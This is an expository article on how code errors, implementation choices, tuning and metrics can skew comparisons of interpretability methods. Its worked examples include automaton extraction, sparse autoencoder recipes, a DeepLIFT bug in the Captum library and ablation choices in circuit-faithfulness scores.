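# How code errors, implementation choices and hyperparameter limits bias comparisons of interpretability methods

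## What a comparison of interpretability methods measures

Interpretability methods are procedures for showing how a trained machine-learning model reaches its outputs, or models designed so that a person can see this directly. Researchers who propose a new method usually run it against older ones and report which scored better. The score depends on the idea behind each method, but also on the method's code, the model it explains, the settings the researchers tried and the measure used to turn explanations into numbers. Any of these can change a ranking. For example, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, traced a bad score for the attribution method DeepLIFT to a popular library's code, which departs from the published design.

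Most interpretability methods are extraction methods. They derive an explanation from an already trained model (the explained model). These explanations vary greatly in form.

Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. For a model that rates loan applicants, salary might get +0.4 and age −0.1. Some methods, such as LIME and SHAP, perturb the inputs and record how the output changes. Others, such as DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, use the model's gradients.

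Rule extraction turns a network into logical rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) gives the example "IF x1 AND NOT x2 AND x5 THEN class 1" for a network with yes-or-no inputs. Some of the methods it reviews use only the network's inputs and outputs, while others write rules for each internal unit and then combine them.

Automaton extraction derives a deterministic finite automaton from a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of hidden activations from step to step. The automaton has a finite set of states and transitions that give the next state for each input symbol. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simple procedure that treats each hidden vector as a state and records which vector follows it after each symbol. If the network tracks whether it has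 received an even or odd number of 1s, two states are enough, since a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing.

Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation that carries out one task. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". A researcher ablates one internal component at a time, meaning they replace its activation, and keeps the components whose ablation destroys the preference for "are".

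A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. It maps an activation vector $x$ to a mostly zero vector $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and reconstructs the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$, in the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Researchers hope that each latent has a recognizable meaning. For example, one latent might be active on legal text and close to zero elsewhere.

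Prototype networks explain their classifications without a separate extraction step. To classify a photograph of a bird, for example, the network compares parts of it with stored patches learned from training images, and the matching patches are the explanation. Comparing two prototype networks therefore means comparing two different models, whereas two extraction methods can be applied to the same model.

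### One comparison from start to finish

Automaton extraction is a convenient example because every stage is small. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) asked which of two ways of extracting automata gives more stable results.

The researchers took some of their data from the seven Tomita languages, a long-standing benchmark of simple sets of strings over the letters a and b. Tomita 5, for example, contains the strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, and the smallest automaton that recognises it has four states. For each language they generated 10,000 training strings of 2 to 50 symbols, 2,000 validation strings, 2,000 test strings of the same lengths and 2,000 longer ones. They also used four Dyck languages, whose strings are properly nested brackets. No finite automaton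 can recognise these languages in full, because brackets can nest to any depth.

The explained models were recurrent networks of four types, each in five sizes and with ten random seeds. For the Tomita languages the team also trained a second set and stopped it early, once validation accuracy passed 85%, to imitate the imperfect networks of real applications. The abstract counts 3,600 networks and the body 3,200. (The arithmetic gives 3,600 with four Dyck languages and 3,200 with two, and the paper's account of its computing budget lists two.)

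The extraction code used two methods. The clustering method collects the hidden activations from every step, sorts them into $k$ groups with a standard clustering algorithm, treats each group as a state and simplifies the resulting automaton. The other method is L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* asks a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a string on which it fails. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the trained network as the teacher, and Dave and colleagues did the same.

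A comparison also depends on hyperparameters, the settings someone chooses before a method runs, such as the number of groups in clustering. With clustering, Dave and colleagues extracted five automata per network, with more states each time, and kept whichever did best on the validation strings. They ran L\* only once per network. Weiss and colleagues had advertised L\*'s lack of parameter tuning as a strength.

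Dave and colleagues measured accuracy on the test strings, the spread of that accuracy over the ten seeds, and the number of states. On fully trained Tomita networks, L\* and clustering reached similar accuracy, but their automata differed greatly in size. On Tomita 5, the largest L\* automata had more than 200 states for three of the four network types, while those from clustering mostly had fewer than ten. With the partially trained networks, L\* failed to produce a valid automaton for two network types on Tomita 3 and Tomita 7. On the Dyck languages, the accuracy of L\* often varied by 16 to 22 percentage points for two network types, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. The team concluded that clustering is the more stable approach.

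### The observed gap as a sum

That conclusion is about two methods. The evidence is about two programs, run on particular networks with particular settings, and one way to keep track of the difference is to write it out. Let $D$ be the observed gap, method A's score minus method B's:

$$D = \Delta + C + I + M + T + E + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap, meaning how much more faithful A is than B on average over the models the claim covers, when both methods run correctly and with good settings. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Each remaining term is the number of points by which another factor shifts the result towards A, or towards B if the term is negative.

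- $C$ is code error, where a program does something its author did not intend. A footnote in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) records errors that the authors found and corrected in the functions for merging and minimising automata, and in the training of the networks as well.
- $I$ is implementation choice, where the published description leaves something open and several readings are defensible. For L\*, one such choice is the set of counterexamples to start from, on which Dave and colleagues found that the extraction depends heavily.
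- $M$ is the explained model: how much further these particular networks tilt the gap than the networks the claim covers would. Good test scores do not settle the matter. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023), networks whose training stopped after five epochs at 100% validation accuracy gave unstable automata, and longer training helped.
- $T$ is tuning. Five attempts against one belongs here, and so do limits on computing power. The authors of *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (2018) reported that some settings of their extraction algorithm exceeded what they could reasonably compute on some datasets.
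- $E$ is metric error, where the score rewards something other than faithfulness.
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise from seeds, sampling and the like.

The sum is exact if each term is defined as the change in the gap when one more thing is corrected, starting with the code, then the implementation, and so on. The size of each term then depends on the order of the corrections, because the terms interact. For example, a low limit on the number of clusters presumably has little effect when a network's activations fall into a few distinct groups, but a large effect when the network is half-trained and its activations are spread out.

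Averaging over repeated comparisons reduces the noise but not the other terms. Let $B = C + I + M + T + E$ be the systematic part and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. Over $n$ independent repeats, positive and negative noise largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. $B$ is the same in every repeat, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The expected squared error of the average gap is therefore $B^2 + \sigma^2/n$, and only the second term falls as $n$ grows.

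More runs can increase confidence in the wrong ranking when systematic terms favour the worse method. Suppose A is truly better by 1 point, the systematic terms favour B by 3, and the noise in the measured difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. A single run puts B ahead about 69% of the time. The average of ten runs puts B ahead about 94% of the time, and the average of a hundred almost certainly does.

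Whether something counts as noise depends on what varies between repeats. If a researcher reuses one trained network throughout, its quirks are part of $M$ and never average out, but if she trains a new one each time, the variation from training is part of $\varepsilon$. This variation can be large. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a study in which 16 identical training runs of a small image classifier ended with accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. Dave and colleagues used ten seeds, which accounts for this variation but not for the effects of anything all ten runs share, such as the L\* code, the best-of-five rule and the size of the networks. Their Tomita networks had between 21 and 3,126 parameters, whereas they say earlier extraction work used much larger ones.

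### Which kind of validity each term threatens

Social scientists have a standard vocabulary for these problems. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) set it out in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) adapted it to machine learning in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. It applies to a comparison of methods roughly as follows.

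Statistical conclusion validity is the soundness of the inference that score varies with method, and by how much; $\varepsilon$ threatens it. Internal validity is the soundness of the inference that the methods caused the gap, rather than another difference between the two sides, such as a bug ($C$) or unequal tuning ($T$). Construct validity is the degree to which what the researchers ran and measured represents the concepts in their claim. It covers $E$ and also $I$, because anyone who writes "L\*" after running one version of L\* is inferring from the version to the concept. External validity is the degree to which the gap holds for other models, data and settings, and it covers $M$.

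Classifying bugs as a threat to internal validity is a little arbitrary. A program that implements L\* incorrectly is arguably not a case of L\* at all, which would make the bug a problem of construct validity. But *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) puts the reimplementation of rival methods under internal validity, and *Validity*, a section of the textbook Bit by Bit, treats faulty procedure in general in much the same way. Its example is an experiment on household electricity use in which researchers worried that assistants might misread the meters, so they had a sample of meters read twice.

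A remedy for one term may do nothing for another. The fault-detection study used the original code packages for every rival method and ran its experiments 15 times. The packages guard against a faulty reimplementation, provided the original code is right, and the repeated runs reduce noise, but neither helps with $M$. König and colleagues make the related point that when small models stand in for large ones, experiments on the small models alone cannot show that a result carries over to the large ones.

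Shadish and colleagues also argue that validity is a property of inferences, not designs. The same experiment can give good support to "this program scored higher than that one on these networks" and poor support to "clustering is more faithful than L\*", because the first claim covers only the programs and networks tested.

### Rerunning, replicating and reimplementing

Desai and colleagues cite a review of 34 definitions of reproducibility and related terms that found no agreed definition. The US National Academies, as *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) quotes them, reserve "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each collected their own data. Other authors have swapped the two meanings, so it is easier to name what changes when a study is repeated.

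A rerun uses the same code and data. With new seeds it gives a new draw of $\varepsilon$, and with the old seeds it checks little more than that the files still work. The rerun is likely to agree with the original, but *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that the result may still be wrong because of errors in the code or data. Desai and colleagues cite a 2017 study that claimed to identify suicidal thinking from brain scans with 91% accuracy. Rerunning its pipeline would presumably have given 91% again, but other researchers later examined the pipeline and found that information from the held-out data had leaked into the choice of features, and the paper was retracted.

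Replication with new data keeps the methods' code and changes the dataset. In interpretability this normally changes the explained model too, since someone has to train a network on the new data. So $M$ and $\varepsilon$ change, but any bug in the extraction code remains.

Reimplementation means writing new code from the published description, which changes $C$ and $I$. It is slow and often fails. Desai and colleagues cite an attempt to reimplement 255 papers without the original code, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. They rate reimplementation above a check that uses the original code, because someone rebuilding an experiment is more likely to run into its flaws. The new code can also have bugs, and a mismatch alone is not enough to tell which version is wrong.

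### Errors without an answer key

In an ordinary prediction task, the held-out labels are an answer key. A bug that scrambles the inputs drags accuracy down towards chance, and somebody goes looking for it. (Leakage is the nasty exception, since it pushes accuracy up.)

Most explanations can't be checked against a known correct answer. Lee and colleagues describe how attribution methods give conflicting scores for the same model, with no good way to tell which is right. If a method assigns a high score to an absurd feature, its code may be broken, or the model may really rely on that feature. People use these methods partly to find out when models rely on absurd features, so they can easily mistake a bug for a discovery.

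In automata extraction, the known grammar gives the correct label for each string, but the network may compute something else. If it does, a correct explanation of the network has to disagree with the grammar. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore separate accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels, from fidelity, which is agreement with the network's outputs. Weiss and colleagues applied L\* to some seemingly perfect networks and quickly found strings that the networks misclassify.

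This affects how to read the result of Dave and colleagues. None of their partially trained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, so an automaton that copied one of them perfectly could not exceed it either, and it might well need far more states than the grammar does. Some of the apparent instability in L\* could therefore come from accurately copying a messy network, although failing to return any valid automaton is a failure either way. Accuracy and closeness to the true number of states cannot settle this, but fidelity scores would help. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) separates two aims of automaton extraction, understanding how a network represents a language and approximating the target automaton well, and the right measure depends on the aim. The case for clustering looks decent when the aim is to approximate the target automaton, but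 it seems open when the aim is to understand the network.

A researcher can at least check fidelity here by running the network on more strings. Pixel attributions can't be checked this way, because no input to an image classifier makes it output how much a given pixel contributed. SAEs have the same problem. Chanin notes that nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers rely on proxy metrics, and he thinks they should stop using two of them.

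Researchers can build models whose workings are known in advance and check a method's attributions against them, but this known answer may not fit a trained model. In one test by Lee and colleagues, where a feature matters even when its value is zero, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.000 on hand-built networks and an average error of 0.345 on networks trained for the same task. Lee and colleagues expected higher attribution errors on the trained networks because those networks also made prediction errors, so the known answer may no longer describe what they do. That is plausible, but the 0.345 alone does not show how much of the error comes from the method and how much from the known answer.

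## Errors in research code and in reimplemented methods

To compare a new interpretability method with older ones, a researcher needs working code for all of them. Some of it is the original code, but much of it is reimplemented by the researcher or by library developers. The term $C$ is the effect of mistakes in this code on the observed gap.

### From the description to the code

Sometimes the published description of a method is wrong. In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) published the recipe that Anthropic's interpretability team uses to train SAEs, as a starting point for outside groups. They first wrote that the decoder weights start as random numbers between $-1/n$ and $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the activation vector, but later corrected the limits to $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 4096$, the misprinted limit is about 0.00024, which is 64 times smaller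 than the correct limit of about 0.0156.

The encoder weights start as a multiple of the decoder weights, so they are also 64 times too small. The part of the initial reconstruction that depends on the input is multiplied by both sets of weights, which makes it 64 × 64 = 4,096 times too small. Checking how often each latent is active would not reveal the error, because the recipe sets the encoder's biases so that each latent is active on the same fixed share of the data at either scale.

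The damage to a fully trained SAE may be small. The recipe uses the Adam optimiser, which typically moves a weight by up to about the learning rate at each step. At the suggested rate of 0.0002, a few hundred steps could make up the difference. This is a guess, because Conerly and colleagues corrected the formula without estimating the effect on trained SAEs.

A reimplementer still has to make decisions when following the corrected recipe. The trained parameter $t$ is the logarithm of a latent's threshold, so the recipe's starting value of $t = 0.1$ gives a threshold of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$. Someone who takes 0.1 to be the threshold itself gets a value 11 times smaller. The recommended strength of the sparsity penalty is "around 10" in one paragraph and 20 in another. The printed dimensions of the decoder matrix also don't fit the vector it multiplies, but this error is fairly harmless because,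 unlike a wrong threshold, it normally makes the code crash.

Other errors happen even when the description is right. Suppose a researcher wants to ablate activations at the word "keys" in the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", and assumes it is the second token. If the tokenizer puts a marker at the start of every text, the second token is "The", and she ablates the wrong position. Some components will probably still affect the output, so her search returns a circuit anyway. Sign errors can be just as hard to notice. Taking the gradient of the usual classification loss, rather than of the correct class's log-probability, reverses the sign of every attribution, but a heat map of absolute values looks the same either way.

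Default values can cause errors when they were chosen for a different setting. Many attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Captum, a popular PyTorch library of attribution methods, uses a baseline of zero unless the user supplies one. Zero is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but mid-grey if they run from −1 to 1. In a linear model, a pixel with weight $w$ and value $x$ contributes $w(x - \text{baseline})$, so a black pixel gets 0 against a black baseline but $-w$ against a grey one when black is −1. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where pixel values typically ran from −1 to 1, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) avoided a grey baseline by setting the baseline for Integrated Gradients to the lowest possible value.

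### Why a broken method still returns a plausible explanation

Attribution code returns a number for every feature even when it has a bug. The buggy code usually still combines the input with the model's weights, so its heat map tends to follow the shapes in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues showed that a plausible heat map proves little, though they were studying bugs in models rather than in extraction code. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the top. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods kept producing much the same heat maps while the upper layers were random. Someone who judged a script by its heat maps could therefore miss that it had failed to load those layers.

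In another test, they explained pictures of clothing twice, once with a network trained on clothing and once with a network trained on handwritten digits. For plain gradients, the two sets of heat maps looked similar, with a structural similarity of 0.70 (1 means identical images), but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

The team also showed 54 people the predictions and attribution maps of dog-breed classifiers and asked whether each model was fit for sale. Participants rejected defective models mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. A bug in extraction code doesn't change the predictions, so there would be no wrong breeds to alert these participants.

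### The DeepLIFT case in XAI-Units

A test with a known answer is more reliable than inspection. Lee and colleagues built the XAI-Units benchmark around small networks whose weights they set by hand. Each network has its own synthetic data and isolates one behaviour, much as a unit test in software engineering checks one function. In the simplest, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The correct attribution for feature $i$ is the change in output when that feature drops to zero:

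$$M(x) - M(x_{-i}) = w_i x_i$$

In other networks, one feature cancels another, changes another's weight, or matters precisely when its value is zero. A few of the tests have no known correct answer. For general Boolean formulas, for instance, the researchers found no suitable baseline, so they used an indirect measure.

The network that exposed the DeepLIFT problem is a classifier. It computes a weighted sum $z_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and a softmax layer turns the logits into probabilities:

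$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Some of its inputs are "common features", which add the same amount to every logit. Adding $b$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^b$, so the probabilities stay the same, and a good method should give these features zero attribution. The researchers' Mask Error is the mean squared attribution on common features. It excludes all other features, so code that returned zero for everything would get a perfect score, although it would fail the weighted-sum test.

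DeepLIFT compares a network's activations on an input with its activations on a baseline. For each non-linear unit, it computes a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It carries these multipliers back to the input features. Each feature's contribution is its overall multiplier times its change from the baseline. The contributions should add up to the change in the model's output, a property called summation-to-delta.

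Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, who introduced DeepLIFT in 2017, suggested that with a softmax output one may prefer to explain the logits rather than the probabilities. For logits, they recommended a normalisation. From a feature's contribution to one class, subtract its average contribution to all $K$ classes:

$$C'_{ic} = C_{ic} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{ik}$$

A common feature contributes equally to every logit, so normalisation reduces its contribution to exactly zero. Lee and colleagues found that Captum wrongly applied the normalisation when users explained the probabilities and omitted it when they explained the logits.

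They measured the effect on their hand-built classifiers, with five trials and 1,000 test inputs. Captum's DeepLIFT had a Mask Error of 62.9 when applied to the softmax outputs, 0.991 when applied to the logits without normalisation, and 0.000 when applied to the logits with normalisation. The error of 0.991 doesn't indicate broken code, since a common feature really does raise each logit. Without normalisation, DeepLIFT correctly identifies what raised the logit, which is different from what changed the prediction.

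On the same classifiers, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, two versions of LIME and two further methods all had errors of 0.000. DeepLIFT therefore moved from last place by a huge margin to joint first, although the idea behind it had not changed. Most of this shift belongs to $C$. Some of it arguably belongs to $I$, implementation choice, because explaining the logits was a preference in the original paper rather than a requirement.

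The problem would have been easy to overlook. The standard deviation over the five trials was 80.5, larger than the mean of 62.9. A conventional t-test of that mean against zero gives about 1.75, well below the 2.78 needed for significance with five trials, so someone without the answer key might have attributed the result to noise. On networks trained for the same task, the default code had an error of only 0.002, so testing only trained networks would not have revealed the problem.

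### What Captum does now

By June 2026, Captum's softmax rule no longer contained the normalisation, which should restore summation-to-delta. Users had publicly reported violations of this property more than four years before XAI-Units. In a 2020 exchange reposted by Lightrun, one user reported that the contributions added up only when the ordinary non-linear rule replaced the softmax rule. Another, working with a language model that classifies film reviews, found a discrepancy of 1,294,020 between the sum of the contributions and the change in output. A different normalisation reduced the discrepancy to about −8.5, which is still far too large when the output is a probability.

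Removing the normalisation does not make the default correct on the XAI-Units test, however. A small example shows why. Take a classifier with two classes, a relevant feature $s$ and a common feature $k$:

$$z_1 = s + k, \qquad z_2 = k$$

With a baseline of zero, both probabilities start at 0.5. When $s = 1$ and $k = 1$, $z_1$ rises by 2 and $p_1$ rises by 0.231, to 0.731. The current rule for a softmax layer divides the change in $p_1$ by the change in $z_1$, which gives a multiplier of 0.116, and it passes nothing back through $z_2$. Each feature gets 0.116. These add up to 0.231, so summation-to-delta holds, but $k$ had no effect on the probability and should have received nothing.

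The problem gets worse when the features nearly cancel. With $s = 1$ and $k = -0.99$, the probability still rises by 0.231, but $z_1$ rises by only 0.01. The multiplier is therefore 23.1, and DeepLIFT assigns 23.1 to $s$ and −22.9 to $k$. The sum is again 0.231. The older code contained the same division, which probably explains why the errors of Lee and colleagues were so large and varied so much between trials. To follow the recommendation of DeepLIFT's inventors, users still have to pass in the logits and normalise the contributions.

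The example also shows that passing the summation-to-delta check doesn't prove that the credit went to the right features, although failing it does prove that something is wrong.

### Other faults in DeepLIFT code

Summation-to-delta does catch some serious bugs. DeepLIFT needs special handling for non-linear layers, and most implementations recognise these layers from a fixed list. If a layer is missing from the list, the code treats it as linear and applies the ordinary gradient, which makes the attributions wrong.

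tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a library that analyses models of biological sequences, has a worked case. The explained model predicts where a protein called GATA2 binds to a stretch of DNA 2,114 letters long. One of its outputs is a total count, and for this output the contributions matched the change in prediction to within about 0.0000002, which is rounding error. The other output is a profile along the sequence, and the code that turns it into a single number uses a softmax in a custom layer. With that layer missing from the list, the discrepancy ranged from 0.66 to 1.40 over 20 reference sequences. Adding the layer brought it back down to rounding error. The faulty run still produced a full set of attributions, along with a warning.

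The check can also flag correct attributions. In the same tutorial, Captum's built-in version returned discrepancies between −2.3 and −3.8 because it computed them after applying a standard correction for DNA data, which the user had requested. After that correction, the sum is no longer supposed to match.

Captum's older mechanism had a related gap. It detected only layer objects, so if a model called a mathematical function directly, that call received an ordinary gradient. Captum now has rules for common functions of this kind, including exponentials and softmax.

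Updates can also break code that used to work. On GitHub, a user reported that Captum's developers had changed the format of the gradients between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, from a tuple containing one tensor to the tensor itself. Code that took element 0 to get the whole tensor would then get only its first slice. The user suspected that nobody had updated the rule for max-pooling, a layer type common in image classifiers. The current code no longer uses the old indexing, and it stops with an error if the gradient has the wrong shape. A description of a comparison that used Captum is therefore incomplete without the version number.

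### How common such errors are

The best available figure for how often research code contains bugs is indirect. Desai and colleagues cite an attempt to reimplement 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The failure rate isn't a bug rate, because a reimplementation can fail when the paper omitted a setting, and can succeed even if the original code contains an error too small to change the main result.

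Even a low bug rate would matter, because comparisons involve many methods. Suppose each baseline (here, each older method in the comparison) independently has a probability $p$ of containing a bug that changes its score. The chance that at least one of $k$ baselines has such a bug is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With six baselines, that is about 26% if $p$ is 5% and 47% if $p$ is 10%. These values of $p$ are illustrative, and the bugs are not independent when baselines share library code.

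The documented bugs can't be used to estimate an error rate either. DeepLIFT has an unusual number of them, but its bugs are also unusually easy to catch. Its code overrides the gradient at every non-linear layer, which gives many opportunities for mistakes, and ordinary users can notice some of them by checking summation-to-delta. LIME's attributions satisfy no such exact identity in general, so for a method like LIME, a lack of reported bugs is weaker evidence that the code is correct. The same is true of research code that only its authors have run.

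### Which way errors push a ranking

A bug usually makes a method perform worse, so a bug in a baseline usually favours the new method. A bug in the new method has the opposite effect, but it is less likely to go unnoticed, because researchers look for the cause when their own method scores badly and have less reason to do so when a baseline gives the low score they hoped for.

A rough calculation shows how much uneven debugging can bias a comparison. Suppose the new method and the baseline are equally good, each implementation has a 10% chance of a bug that lowers its score by 5 points, and the researcher fixes 80% of the bugs in her own method but only 20% of those in the baseline. The chances of a remaining bug are then 2% for the new method and 8% for the baseline. The new method falsely appears better in about 7.8% of comparisons and falsely appears worse in about 1.8%. False wins are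 therefore more than four times as common as false losses, even before accounting for researchers being more likely to publish wins.

XAI-Units was not promoting a rival to DeepLIFT, which may be one reason it investigated DeepLIFT's bad score. Researchers who used Captum's DeepLIFT on softmax outputs as a baseline for their own new attribution method would have had less reason to investigate one.

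This bias matters less when a paper claims that its new method beats all existing ones, because a baseline bug can then create a false win only if it affects the strongest baseline. A bug in a weaker baseline still makes that baseline's score wrong. Some bugs also limit the bias by raising scores instead of lowering them. For example, code that wrongly returned zeros would do very well on the Mask Error. However, a researcher whose own method did surprisingly well because of such a bug might not look for it, which also favours the new method.

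Leakage of evaluation data, as in the retracted brain-scan study, can favor either the new method or the baseline. If someone comparing ways of extracting automata chose the number of clusters by accuracy on the test strings, clustering would gain an advantage over L\*, which has no such setting, whether clustering was the new method or the baseline. Similarly, an older SAE downloaded from the internet might have been trained on the evaluation text when the new one was not. The bias favors whichever method had access to the data, and readers can only work out which one did from a detailed account of the procedure.

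### The authors' code or one framework

Researchers comparing methods commonly either run each method's original code or run everything in one framework. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) argue for a framework. All the algorithms in their library share an interface, which makes them easy to switch between and compare. It is also easier to give every method the same input, target and baseline, whereas separate packages have their own defaults. If the packages need different machine-learning frameworks, researchers may also have to convert the explained model, and then the methods no longer explain exactly the same model.

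The drawback is that the library's developers reimplement other people's methods, so a single misreading affects everyone who uses the library. They may also omit part of a method. Captum implements only one of DeepLIFT's two rules, Rescale, and omits RevealCancel. Lee and colleagues link the design of RevealCancel, among other methods, to the problem of features that cancel each other. On their hand-built networks with such features, Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 0.175, against 0.055 for the best method. This is a fair score for Rescale but weak evidence about DeepLIFT as a whole, because the more relevant rule wasn't tested.

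Adebayo and colleagues reimplemented all their attribution methods in one code base, benchmarked the results against public implementations, and then used the public code for the study. This takes more work, particularly with 15 methods, but rebuilding a method forces the researcher to learn what its settings do. A mismatch between the two versions also reveals a problem before it can affect the ranking.

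Public code for a method is not always written by its inventors, though. For the gradient-based methods, the team used the iNNvestigate package, whose developers include inventors of some of its methods, such as PatternNet, but not of others, such as SmoothGrad. One implementation can also be based on another. According to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, the library's DeepLIFT code builds on Captum's, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between programs written separately.

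When a published description and an implementation disagree, either can be wrong. The DeepLIFT error was in the library, but the error in Anthropic's SAE recipe was in the published formula, so someone who followed it exactly would have ended up further from the method Anthropic used than someone who had the code. A small model with a known answer can often show which version is right. The two-class example above takes a few minutes to work out by hand, and it would reveal the error in any DeepLIFT code that gives credit to the common feature.

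For most comparisons, the original code seems the better choice for the final run, as long as the researcher sets the input, target and baseline instead of accepting each package's defaults. If there is only time to reimplement one method as a check, it should be the strongest baseline method, since the claim that the new method is better depends mostly on that method's score.

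## Correct implementations that give different results

Two programmers can follow the same published description, make no mistakes and still get different results. Debugging can't remove this effect of implementation choice, the term $I$. Circuit discovery is useful for studying it because researchers score a circuit by running an ablation experiment, which they can set up in many reasonable ways.

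### Six choices in one ablation

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure this with the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the average logit difference by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the paper reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

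Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind a figure like this.

| Choice | Options | The published IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: the units into which the model is divided | Layers, attention heads, neurons, sparse features | Attention heads |
| Component: what the researcher replaces | A node (a unit's whole output), an edge (the signal from one unit to one other), a whole path from input to output | Nodes |
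| Value: what goes in its place | Zeros, noise, the mean over many prompts, the value from another prompt (resampling) | Mean |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit does not specify | Specific positions |
| Direction | Run a normal prompt and destroy information, or run a corrupted prompt and restore it | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

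Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. Miller and colleagues also tabulated the settings of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six choices.

Researchers can replace a node's output, which sends the replacement to every later component, or replace an edge, which sends it to only one.

The replacement value determines what information is removed. Zeros remove everything the activation carried, while a mean or a resampled value removes only what varies between prompts. For IOI, the replacement prompts use the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so the replacement activations can still carry the information that a name should come next, but not which name.

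### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed how they tested it. The circuit's discoverers had specified it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. When the test used edges and specific token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the full model's does, not that the circuit is more faithful. The excess presumably arises because some of the ablated connections work against the correct answer.

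Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, rather than only outside the specified ones, also consistently lowered the scores. The original test computed the mean from about seven prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more.

They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One helps a 2.8-billion-parameter model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit's accuracy was very different under mean ablation and resampling. Ablating the whole model shows part of the reason. With mean ablation, the model guesses and gets about 33% right. With resampling, it gets 0% right, because resampling replaces the correct answer with one from the other prompt, which always names a player of a different sport.

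The choice of replacement value does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the attention heads responsible reduced its accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and returned its accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each example. That experiment replaced only a few heads, whereas the IOI test replaces nearly everything except the circuit, so its replacement values have more room to affect the result.

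### The order of averaging

Researchers can also process the same measurements differently. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and circuit A has 3 and 2. One option is to average first and then divide:

$$\frac{(3 + 2)/2}{(4 + 1)/2} = 100\%$$

The other is to divide first and then average:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = \frac{75\% + 200\%}{2} = 137.5\%$$

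The first formula weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the 75% counts four times as much as the 200%. The second weights the prompts equally, which makes it very sensitive to prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The IOI team had averaged before dividing, and dividing first gave substantially higher scores.

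The order of averaging and dividing can reverse a ranking. Suppose circuit B has logit differences of 3.6 and 0.9, each 90% of the full model's, so it scores 90% under either formula. If the best score is the one closest to 100%, A ranks higher if the researcher averages first, but B does if she divides first. B seems the better circuit here, because A is off by a full point on each prompt and its errors cancel out when averaged.

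Averaging first remains in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as a ratio of averages, after subtracting the score of an empty circuit (one where everything is ablated):

$$F = \frac{\bar{m}_C - \bar{m}_\emptyset}{\bar{m}_M - \bar{m}_\emptyset}$$

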